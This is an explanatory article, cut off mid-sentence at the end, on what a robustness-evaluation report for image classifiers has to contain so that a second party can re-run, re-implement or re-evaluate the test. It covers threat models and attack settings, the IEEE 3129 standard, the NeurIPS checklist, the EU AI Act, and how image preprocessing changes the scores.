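# Reproducibility of robustness evaluations: what a report must contain so that a second party can repeat the test

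## What it means to repeat a robustness test

A robustness evaluation tests how often an AI system stays correct on corrupted or attacked inputs. The standard case is image recognition, where the system is a classifier, a program (today usually a neural network) that assigns a picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. A classifier can label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still fail when the same photographs are fogged, heavily compressed or deliberately altered in ways too faint for a person to notice. Developers who claim that a model withstands such changes support the claim with a measured figure. Whether anyone else can check that figure depends on what the developers wrote down and released.

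### How the test works

The tester starts with correctly labeled images and runs the classifier on them. The share of its answers that match the labels is its clean accuracy. The tester then alters the images, runs the classifier again and reports the share of answers that still match the original labels.

Some alterations are corruptions, which are non-malicious changes such as noise, blur, fog or compression, each applied at a stated severity level. A corruption does not depend on the classifier, so every model under test can receive the same fogged photograph. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the system err, usually starting afresh for each image and each model. In a common version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the program works out which change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, moves every pixel a small step in that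 direction, trims any change that exceeds the permitted size, and repeats. The IEEE standard *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023) covers both corruptions and attacks.

The permitted size is the perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon). Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. For an original image x, an altered image x′ is a valid adversarial example if

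D(x, x′) ≤ ε, and the classifier gets x′ wrong,

where D is some measure of distance between the two images. For pictures the common choice is the L∞ norm, under which ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Many tests set ε at 8/255. Image files typically store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

The bound is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and may query. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (the "white-box" case) can compute the directions that PGD needs. An attacker who can only send images and read the answers ("black-box") has to estimate those directions or build the attack on another model. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the robustness claim. Without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim, or anyone could trivially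 contradict it by grossly altering the image.

In an invented example, a classifier labels nine of ten unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. When the tester adds fog to the images, the classifier gets seven right, or 70%. An attack with ε = 8/255 on the unaltered images makes the classifier mislabel four of the nine it had right, leaving five correct. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack, here 50%.

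*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) says that reporting robust accuracy beside clean accuracy has become standard, but warns that robust accuracy is particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation. In the example, the same attack with fewer search steps might have found a harmful change for only two of the nine images, and the same classifier would then have scored 70%.

### Three kinds of repeat

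A second party can repeat the test as a re-run, a re-implementation or a re-evaluation. A re-run uses the first party's own code, model and data. A re-implementation rebuilds the test from the written report alone. A re-evaluation tests the same claim with different or stronger attacks.

A re-run depends more on the released files than on the paper's text. The second party needs the images, the attack code with its settings, the software versions and the checkpoint (the saved weights of the particular trained model). Carlini and colleagues note that a defence (a model or component designed to resist attacks) is hard to specify completely within the eight pages that many conferences allow, and they regard the source code as the definitive reference. They also ask authors to release the exact model that produced the published numbers, because comparisons made with another model may not hold.

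If the re-run matches the published figure, that figure follows from the released materials. This rules out a copying mistake or a table filled in from a different model, but not an error in the code, since the second party runs the same error. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, a survey of machine-learning papers at security conferences, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) concede in a footnote that bad code that leads to a false claim will carry through a whole reproducibility study.

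*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes a flaw in the released evaluation code for Sabre, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted. The code gave the attack a poor substitute for the information it needed to search well. When Carlini changed one line, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell to 0%. Re-running the unmodified code would have repeated the mistake.

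Re-implementation can catch an error of that sort, because the second party writes fresh code and is unlikely to repeat the mistake. But the report must be much more complete, because the second party has to guess any setting it omits that affects the result. Agreement between the two results is good evidence that the description is sufficient and that the number does not depend on a quirk of the original program. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either program may contain a bug or the report may have left out a setting. Re-implementation is also slow. Carlini and colleagues mention an analysis of defences from a 2018 conference in which re-implementing the defences took five times longer than testing them.

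A second party can re-evaluate a defence without the original attack code, but needs the model, or enough material to rebuild it, and an exact threat model, because a stronger attack refutes the robustness claim only if it stays within the stated limits. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to resist changes of at most 1.5 in the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of a change. An attacker who defeats it with changes of 0.1 in the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one pixel, has learned something useful about the model but has not refuted the claim, which did not cover such changes. If an attack within the limits succeeds, the robustness claim was too high, and if it fails, the claim becomes somewhat more credible.

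### Reproducibility and replicability

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that what one discipline calls "reproducibility" is often what another calls "replicability", and it defined both terms. Reproducibility is obtaining consistent results using the same input data, computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is obtaining consistent results "across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", where each study has obtained its own data. The National Academies often expect nearly bit-for-bit agreement when a result is reproduced, but they treat replication as a matter of degree.

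In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, defined "replicability" as getting a result again with the authors' own artefacts (their code, data and models) and "reproducibility" as getting it again with newly developed ones. ACM announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it had swapped the two terms, on the advice of the US standards body for information, NISO, so that computing would match other sciences. Readers therefore have to check the date of a computing paper that uses either word. Even ACM's archived page for the old scheme, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), now has the phrase "different team, different experimental setup" above a definition that involves the authors' own artefacts.

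Neither pair of definitions fits robustness tests exactly. A re-run is reproducibility in the National Academies' sense. A re-implementation on the same public test images falls between their two terms because only the code is new. A re-evaluation comes closest to replication, but the second party is usually trying to overturn the result rather than confirm it. The names re-run, re-implementation and re-evaluation avoid this problem because they describe what the second party does. From here on, "repeat" covers all three, and "reproducibility" on its own has the National Academies' meaning.

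The distinction matters in practice because success at one kind of repeat does not imply success at another. *SoK*, a survey of about thirty years of these definitions for computer security, observes that an experiment can be reproducible without being replicable, and vice versa. Attack results are especially likely to be reproducible but not replicable.

### Why a failed attack does not prove robustness

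When a tester runs a classifier on fogged photographs, they directly observe whether it labels each one correctly. In an attack test, the claim is that no permitted change makes the classifier err, but the tester observes only that one search procedure failed to find such a change. The tester cannot check every permitted change because there are too many. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 positions in three colours), and under ε = 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so a single image has up to 17^3072 altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

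Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

Let R be the share of test images for which no permitted change causes an error, and let R(A) be the share that survive attack A. Every image that A defeats is truly vulnerable, but A may miss others, so

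R ≤ R(A).

An attack can give only an upper limit on robustness. A lower limit requires a mathematical proof that no harmful change exists for the tested images. Such proofs are possible for some specially designed models, but not for most models. When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022, *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*).

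In an invented example, a developer attacks a model on 1,000 images with a weak attack and reports a robust accuracy of 60%. A second party re-runs the test with the same code, checkpoint and images and reproduces the result exactly, with 600 images classified correctly. A third party then applies a stronger attack under the same threat model, and the model classifies only 50 images correctly, or 5%. Changes that make the model misclassify the other 550 of those 600 images had existed all along. The re-run confirmed what the weak attack achieved, but neither it nor the original test gave good grounds for believing that the model resists attack on 60% of images.

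Something very close to this happened with a defence named Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the defence authors' released code and ran the attack that those authors had used. They measured a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 (a mean over ten runs on 100 images), consistent with the figure in the authors' repository. It was a near re-run rather than an exact one, because the authors had not released the larger models behind their highest numbers. The team then kept ε at 8/255 and improved the attack:

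| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
| Plain PGD | 54.0% |
| PGD built on a simplified copy of the model, then tried on the real one | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the model's random choices | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different error measure | 11.3% |

The original attack was AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of attacks with no parameters for the user to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field. A fixed attack makes results easy to compare and re-run. AutoAttack did poorly against this defence because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The stronger attack was adaptive, meaning that its designers had fitted it to this particular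 defence.

A tester can check for weakness of this kind before publishing. Zimmermann and colleagues propose replacing only a classifier's last layer, with the new layer trained so that every image in the check is certain to have a harmful change within the bound. The tester then runs the original attack on this deliberately vulnerable model. If the attack misses changes known to exist, it cannot support a claim that the original model has none. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the check. A failure means that the evaluation gives little reason to think the defence is strong, but it does not show that the defence is weak. When Zhang and colleagues ran the check with the original evaluation code for Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the attack passed in just 60% of cases.

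Re-evaluations can also be wrong. The first version of the Zhang report had a bug in its attack, which ran in several stages. Each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the alterations grew to ten times the bound. Stanislav Fort, a co-author of the defence, found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

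Anyone who has the original image, the altered image and the model can verify a successful attack without repeating the search, by checking that the change stays within ε and that the model's label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that the attack program save its final images to disk and that a separate script, which shares nothing with the attack, test them against the original model and data.

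## What standards and checklists require in the report

Saved images and a checking script help a second party only if the tester hands them over with a record of how the test ran. For image recognition, IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, sets out what that record should contain in standard 3129-2023, which appeared in June 2023 and is still active. The standard covers services that receive a picture through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another, and return a label or an object's position, so the test is black-box.

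The standard is voluntary, but a purchaser can make it compulsory by writing it into a contract. The exact wording then matters, because IEEE reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. Clause 4.6, which describes the evaluation process, uses "shall" for the plan and for the contents of the report.

### From the plan to the report

Clause 4.5 distinguishes three roles. The test requester asks for the test, the tester performs it, and the service provider offers the tested system. One party can hold several roles. A company that tests its own service before launch holds all three, while a hospital that hires a laboratory to compare two commercial services is only the requester.

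An evaluation under clause 4.6 starts with a plan. The corruption tests come next, then the attacks, then the report. Whatever contract the tester and requester sign beforehand lies outside the standard. In the plan they have to settle five matters:

- the target service and how to reach it, including API calls, accounts and credentials
- the corruptions and attacks
- the source of the images
- parameters that depend on the type of service, such as how confident an object detector must be before a detection counts
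- parameters of each corruption or attack, such as the severity level or ε

The report must then contain at least seven items:

1. the target service
2. information about the tester
3. a description of each test, with the image source, the attack or corruption, and the steps
4. the metrics
5. the parameter settings for this type of service
6. the parameter settings for each attack or corruption
7. the results

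Clause 5.4 adds requirements for query attacks, which search for a harmful change by calling the service repeatedly. The tester must set a query budget, the maximum number of calls allowed per image, and calculate the attack success rate and the average number of calls. The budget belongs under item 6 and the two figures under item 7. A second party needs the budget because an attack that succeeds on 70% of images with 10,000 calls each might succeed on far fewer with 500.

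Clause 4.6 ends with the tester submitting the report and any other information that the requester needs to repeat the evaluation. Under IEEE's rules on wording, this is not strictly a requirement, because the clause says that the report and the other information "are submitted" and does not use the word "shall". The drafters probably meant it as a requirement, since the information would serve little purpose otherwise, but a requester who intends to rely on it would be safer putting the duty in the contract.

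The second party in clause 4.6 is the requester. Customers, competitors, regulators and outside researchers get no right to the report or to the other information, and the clause requires nobody to publish either. When a provider tests its own service, the handover takes place within one company. Someone who reads in the product brochure that the service "withstands 90% of attacks" has no right under the standard to see the settings behind that figure.

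### What the parties settle between themselves

The standard leaves the requester and tester to negotiate almost entirely how difficult the test is. Under clause 5.2 they choose the corruptions and agree on the severities. Under clause 5.4 they also choose the attacks. The clause does not prescribe a value of ε, but it requires them to fix one before the attacks begin.

Annex A of the IEEE standard describes 28 attacks that testers should try, of which 16 are query attacks and 12 are transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the tester uses a surrogate model (one the tester can inspect) to alter images, then tries those images on the target. IEEE classes the annex as informative, so a tester can skip any of these attacks and still conform.

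The parties also negotiate what counts as a correct answer. A service may return several labels with a confidence for each, and clause 4.7.6 lets the parties accept only the top answer, any of the top few, or any answer above an agreed confidence.

This freedom makes sense because a face-recognition gate and an app that identifies garden plants face different threats, and a compulsory list of attacks would soon be out of date. But it also means that two reports can conform to the standard and still give very different figures for the same service.

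In an invented example, a provider and its laboratory agree on light fog, a one-step attack with ε = 2/255, and a rule that accepts any of the service's top five answers. A customer and a second laboratory agree on heavy fog, a 100-step attack with ε = 8/255, and a rule that accepts only the top answer. The first report gives a robust accuracy of 85% and the second gives 20%. A reader can see from items 3 to 6 of the two reports why the figures differ, and either requester could ask for a repeat. Given only the percentages, the reader might wrongly conclude that one laboratory had made a mistake.

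The standard's example in Annex B has less detail than clause 4.6 requires. It describes a test of an image classification service using images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. It lists 16 corruptions, four artistic styles (such as redrawing the photograph as a sketch) and 24 attacks, but gives no severity level, ε, query budget or number of images. Three of the attack names, NES, RGF and SinglePixelAttack, have no entry of their own in Annex A. The example also refers to clause 4.7.6.1 for the correctness rule, but that clause deals with the sets of labels, and the correctness rules for labels are in 4.7.6.2.

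The example is only an illustration and looks more like a plan than a finished report. Still, a tester who used it as a template would omit the parameter settings, which clause 4.6 requires in both plans and reports.

### Six details missing from the list

The seven items do not expressly include the model version, the test date, the software versions, the seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the exact list of images or the surrogate model. The tester might still have to give the requester some of these as "other information", depending on what the requester needs to "repeat" the test, a term which the standard does not define.

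**The image list** is the clearest case. Clause 5.1 recommends at least 10,000 images and allows the tester to take them from a public dataset, the web, or a collection that the tester or requester already holds. A report that gives only the name "ImageNet" would satisfy item 3, but the part of ImageNet that researchers usually test on has 50,000 images, and the name does not identify which 10,000 the tester used. For images gathered from the web, a second party needs the image files, because pages change and disappear. Repeating the test on the same images requires the list, which the tester already has, so the hand-over should include it.

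The requester needs **the surrogate model** to repeat a transfer attack, because the tester computes the altered images on it. A different surrogate produces different altered images and often a different success rate. The "steps" in item 3 or the attack parameters in item 6 arguably already cover the surrogate. If the tester instead hands over the altered images, the requester can send them to the service again, but this checks only the scoring and not the search that produced the images.

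Whether the report must include **the seed and the software versions** is less clear. PGD often begins from a random point near the original image, and a masking corruption covers a random part of the picture. Two releases of the same attack program may also use different default step sizes. A requester therefore needs the seed and the software versions to obtain exactly the same altered images. If the requester wants to rebuild the test and get roughly the same percentage, the tester could reasonably reply that the stated parameters are enough. The parties can avoid this dispute by stating in the plan which kind of repeat they intend.

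**The test date** is easy to record. A provider can update a service at any time, and without the date the requester cannot match the test to the provider's release history.

**The model version** is harder, because often only the provider knows it. The plan identifies the service by its type and how to reach it, but the provider can replace the model without changing the API address. A provider that requested the test can look up the version in its own records. If a customer requested it, perhaps neither the customer nor the tester ever learns the version, in which case the tester cannot pass it on.

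Clause 4.7.6.1 of the standard requires the tester to obtain from the provider the label sets, which are the lists of answers that the service can give. The standard could have required the tester to ask for the version too, but it does not. The report list does not include the label sets, although a second party who prepares new test images needs them to label the images in the same way.

It is hard to tell how often testers have run into these gaps. The OECD invites users of the standard to describe their experience in *IEEE 3129-2023*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the entry contains no use cases so far. This is only weak evidence that few people use the standard, because such contributions are voluntary.

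### The companion standard for language services

The working group behind 3129 also wrote 3168-2024, a standard for services that process language, which IEEE approved in March 2024. It covers accidental changes to text, such as a missing letter or a repeated word, and attacks that alter characters, words or whole sentences to make the service answer wrongly. IEEE's summary of the standard mentions a test method, the cases to test, and the metrics with their formulas, but no list of report contents, so the seven items of 3129 may not carry over.

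The standard's age also limits its use. IEEE authorised the project in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. The summary describes services that produce "incorrect results", which fits a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative better than one that writes long answers.

### Checklists for researchers

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 checklist for a different purpose: to help researchers who propose a defence discover for themselves that their attacks were too weak. The checklist is now mainly of historical interest. They expected this, dating the list 18 February 2019 and predicting that the common mistakes would change.

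Part of the checklist covers what authors should report and release. They should state the threat model and the clean accuracy, describe every attack with all its hyperparameters (settings a person chooses, such as the number of steps), and say whether each attack aimed at a particular wrong label or at any wrong label. The released code should come with an installation guide that covers all the other software it depends on. A single command should be enough to classify one image with the defence switched on. The checklist includes this last item because developers usually write evaluation code for speed, but a newcomer who wants to confirm a result needs simple, correct code.

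Other parts ask for extra experiments whose results also help a second party. One plots the attack success rate against ε, increasing ε until the attack succeeds on every image. Suppose two programs that should be identical both give a robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 8/255, but at ε = 4/255 one gives 80% and the other 65%. If the first party published only the figure for 8/255, the second party would wrongly believe that its program matched. The curve can also expose an error in the original test, because an attack that still fails on some images when allowed almost unlimited changes probably contains a bug.

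A report can satisfy the IEEE list but fail the checklist by Carlini and colleagues. They tell authors never to rely only on the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, because many defences that stop it fail against stronger attacks. The parties to a 3129 evaluation could still agree to use only that method. Their report would be repeatable but would give little evidence of robustness. The checklist, however, has no item for the date of the test or the identity of the tester. Carlini and colleagues also warn readers not to use it as a pass mark. They think some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all.

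The conference NeurIPS, one of the main venues for machine-learning research, applies a more general checklist to everything it publishes. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to answer sixteen questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and to justify each answer in a sentence or two. The conference rejects papers without the checklist before review, and it publishes the answers with the accepted papers. Six of the questions bear on repeating a test:

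- **Question 4** asks whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not the authors release code.
- **Question 5** asks for open access to the data and code, with the exact command and software environment.
- **Question 6** asks for the training and test details, including how the authors chose the hyperparameters.
- **Question 7** asks for error bars or similar information, and for the source of variation that they capture.
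- **Question 8** asks for the type of computer, the memory and the running time.
- **Question 12** asks for the version of any existing code, data or model that the authors used.

A good answer to question 4 should let a second party re-implement the test, and a good answer to question 5 should let them re-run it. Question 7 matters for attacks that make random choices. An error bar from ten runs of an attack on the same 100 images measures the randomness of the attack, but not how much the figure would change with another 100 images. The answer to question 8 lets a second party estimate how much compute the repeat will need, which can be a lot when an attack takes thousands of steps per image.

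Authors must complete the form, but they may answer "no" to its questions. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is generally not a reason to reject a paper if the authors explain it, and that reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution. The conference is stricter about question 4, warning that a "no" will be poorly received if the paper includes experiments. For closed models, it accepts limited access, such as access for registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. "N/A" can mean either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available, so readers need the justification to know which is meant.

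NeurIPS goes somewhat further in its 2026 handbook, where the code of ethics states that any submitted work should come with enough information to reproduce the results. Authors may upload code and data in one file of up to 100 megabytes, which can be too small for a model checkpoint. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, takes up about 102 megabytes, with about 25.6 million weights at four bytes each. Authors can link to larger files stored elsewhere.

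The checklist has no question about threat models, ε or attacks, because it has to suit every kind of machine-learning paper. Authors who describe their model's training in detail but forget to report the attack's step size could answer "yes" to question 6 in good faith, and a reviewer would have to notice the omission.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some record-keeping a legal duty. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up technical documentation before putting it on the market, and Annex IV sets the minimum contents. High-risk systems include many that identify people at a distance by their faces, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately robust and lists adversarial examples among the threats providers may have to address.

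Point 2(g) of Annex IV to the EU AI Act requires the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Point 1 adds the version of the system and the versions of relevant software. The IEEE list does not include the date, the system version or the software versions.

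Annex IV is much less specific about attacks. It does not mention perturbation bounds, severity levels, seeds or lists of images. A log could record every setting of every attack, or it could contain only a single line saying that the system passed. An authority could object that the single line does not describe the "procedures used", but the Annex does not specify how much detail is required.

The documentation lets national authorities and the bodies that assess high-risk systems check compliance, and the provider has to keep it for ten years. Like clause 4.6, these rules do not serve the general public, and the Act does not require the provider to publish the test reports.

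The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Submitting a 3129 report will not be enough on its own, because IEEE states that compliance with its standards does not amount to compliance with any regulation. But a full 3129 report with a date, a signature and version numbers would supply much of what point 2(g) requires.

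### Guidance on benchmarks for language models

The US standards agency NIST is drafting voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, in which a program gives a language model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST writes that consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard reporting format, likewise argues that reporting standards for language technology have not kept pace with its use.

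Running a benchmark and reporting it well does not amount to a robustness evaluation, because the benchmark may contain no corrupted or hostile inputs. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published guidance on automated evaluations in July that expressly excludes adversarial probing. It excludes even tests that a program can run unaided, such as checks on whether a model refuses harmful requests. For testers who attack language models, the guidance is therefore not a counterpart to the seven items in clause 4.6.

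### The documents compared

The last column of the table shows which of the six details missing from the 3129 list each document covers.

| Document | Force | Who receives the record | What it asks for | Coverage of the six missing details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3129-2023, images | Voluntary; binding if a contract adopts it | The test requester | Seven report items, plus information needed to repeat the test | None by name; some as "other information" |
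| IEEE 3168-2024, language | Voluntary | Not specified in the summary | Test cases, metrics and formulas, according to the summary | No report list in the summary |
| Checklist of Carlini and colleagues, 2019 | Advice | Readers of the paper | Threat model, all attack settings, success curve, code and trained model | Exact model; software dependencies |
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | Form compulsory; a justified "no" is usually acceptable | Reviewers, then readers | Enough detail to reproduce the main results; settings, error bars, computing resources | Software environment; versions of existing models and code |
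| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Law for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Authorities and assessment bodies | Test procedures, data characteristics, metrics, logs, signed reports | Test date; system version; software versions |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of 2026 | Voluntary | Users of evaluation reports | Practices for choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | No report items in the announcement |

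Going by the table, none of these documents explicitly asks for the seed, the exact list of images or the surrogate model. NeurIPS comes close on the first two. It gives random initialisation as an example of a source of variation that authors should state, and it asks how they split the data and how others can obtain the raw and prepared versions. Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model. An author who follows their advice to describe each attack fully would probably identify the surrogate, but their checklist does not list it as something to report.

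The legal duty is the least specific about attacks, while the detailed lists of attack settings are voluntary. For a tester working under 3129, the simplest remedy is to use clause 4.6, which lets the requester and tester agree on further contents for the report. They can write all six details into the plan before sending the first image to the service. If the requester is a customer, the plan should also require someone to ask the provider for the model version.

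## The test images: source, selection and processing

Two laboratories that test "on ImageNet" can easily use different test data. They may pick different photographs, attach different labels, or shrink the same photographs with different software. Any of these choices can change the score, sometimes by more than the corruption or attack under test does.

### Which images, in which order, with which labels

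The ImageNet validation set, which is usually used for testing, contains 50,000 photographs, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If two testers each draw 10,000 of them at random, sampling error should separate their scores by only about a percentage point. Non-random selection is a bigger problem. "The first 10,000 images" are a mixture of all the classes if the files are in their original numerical order, but cover only 200 classes if the files are sorted into one folder per class, as many programs expect. A subset without ImageNet's many dog breeds, which are easy to confuse, is probably an easier test.

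The order of the images matters when a corruption is random, because a program draws its random numbers in sequence. Even with the same seed, the 17th image gets a different pattern of noise if it moves to 18th place.

The report should also identify the labels. IEEE gives the example of a photograph labelled "ball games" in one label set and "baseball" in another. If the tester collected the images from the web, a second party also needs the labelling instructions, the number of people who saw each image, and the rule for settling disagreements.

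Some testers drop the images that the model already gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image. Suppose a model classifies 8,000 of 10,000 clean images correctly, and 4,000 after an attack. Its score is 40% if the tester counts all the images, but 50% if the tester counts only those the model originally classified correctly. The formulas in IEEE 3129 divide by all the clean images. The standard also requires the tester to use the same clean images for the corruptions and the attacks, so one list of images can cover the whole evaluation.

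### From the file to the model input

A classifier does not receive the image file itself. Suppose the file is a JPEG photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high, and the classifier accepts only 224 × 224 pixels. A typical program takes five steps:

| Step | In the example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the file into pixel values | 500 × 375 pixels in three colours | Decoder and version; treatment of colour and of the camera's rotation tag |
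| Resize | 341 × 256 pixels | Library and version; interpolation method; antialiasing; whether the proportions stay the same |
| Crop | The central 224 × 224 pixels | Size and position; seed if the position is random |
| Scale | A red value of 120 becomes 120/255 = 0.471 | Range of values; any rounding |
| Normalise | (0.471 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ −0.06 | Mean and standard deviation for each colour; order of the colours |

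A short description is most likely to mislead when it covers resizing. A program computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, and the weights depend on the software. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) describes how two software libraries, Pillow and JAX, average over a wider area when they shrink an image, while a third, scikit-image, blurs the image first. The paper also found that a classifier's top answer can depend on how an image reaches its final size. It used no labels, so the changed answers may have been better or worse.

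*Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) measured how image resizing affected the scores of models that measure a baby's head on images from a new ultrasound device. Squeezing each image into the required shape gave a mean error of 49.45 mm. Keeping the proportions and filling the empty space with a border reduced the error to 16.59 mm, with the same images and checkpoints. A report that omitted this step would have made the new device look about three times worse than it was, although a large performance gap remained even with the best processing.

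Processing can reverse a conclusion about robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) scored detectors on how well they separate generated pictures from photographs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With every image resized to 512 pixels, JPEG compression appeared to raise one detector's score from 0.740 to 0.762. At native size, compression lowered the same detector's score from 0.735 to 0.693. The paper attributes the apparent improvement partly to a bias in the dataset's file formats. For pictures from one generator, BigGAN, changing only the processing moved another detector's score from 0.911 to 0.528.

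The report must also state where in this sequence the attack acts. Carlini and colleagues observe that research on attacks often assumes, without saying so, that the attacker can alter the model's input directly. In the example, an attack on the input can set each of its 150,528 values separately. The file has 562,500 values, but changes to them have to survive the resizing, and any change outside the crop has no effect.

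The effect of the perturbation bound also depends on the processing stage at which it is applied. If ε = 8/255 is applied after normalising, the attack can change a red value by only about 1.8 brightness levels (8 × 0.229) instead of eight. Under the L2 norm, the measured change also depends on image size. Raising every value of a 448 × 448 colour image by one level is a change of about 776, but after the width and height are halved, the same change measures about 388. A sufficient description would be "ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm, on the 224 × 224 image, after cropping and before normalising".

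A tester who evaluates a service through an API usually cannot see how the provider resizes an image, but they can keep the exact file they sent and record its format and dimensions.

### New images collected by the original recipe

A second party that cannot get the original images may try to collect equivalent ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 they took new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and two of the authors did the work of the original student labellers. For ImageNet they collected photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images. The team then ran existing models on them without any corruption or attack:

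| Test set | Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than sampling error could explain. The newest models tended to lose the least, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If the drop had come from years of tuning models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

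*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of the ImageNet accuracy drop. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a label fits an image. They had only about ten workers' answers per image, so a doubtful image could score well by luck. The unfiltered Flickr pictures included more doubtful images than ImageNet did, so more of their high scores were due to luck.

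Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The first team had measured 71% and 73%, which made the new images look slightly easier. After correcting for the bias in those earlier measurements, Engstrom and colleagues left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

These experiments measured clean accuracy, but the same problem affects robustness tests. Suppose a provider reports 60% accuracy in fog, and a second laboratory collects new photographs by the same procedure and gets 50%. The results could differ even if neither made a mistake. The second laboratory should at least measure clean accuracy on its own images. It would learn more by also testing another model whose scores on the original images are known, since a similar drop for both models would suggest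 that the new images are harder.

### ImageNet-C as files and as code

A second party may be able to either download corrupted images or generate them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, making 75 versions of each and 3.75 million images in total. Hendrycks and Dietterich released both the image files and the code to generate them.

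Running the code does not produce the same images as those in the files. The code adds random variation where possible, so each fog cloud is unique. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the files as "lightly compressed JPEGs", and pointed out that noisy images in the set therefore have slight compression damage too. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which makes up most of random noise.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared the released files with corruptions generated in memory and passed straight to the model. An InceptionV3 model trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when it was generated in memory, but only 10% accurate on the released files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

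The comparison between models changed as well. Averaged over the five severities, training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files. For fog, the order of the two models depended on the version:

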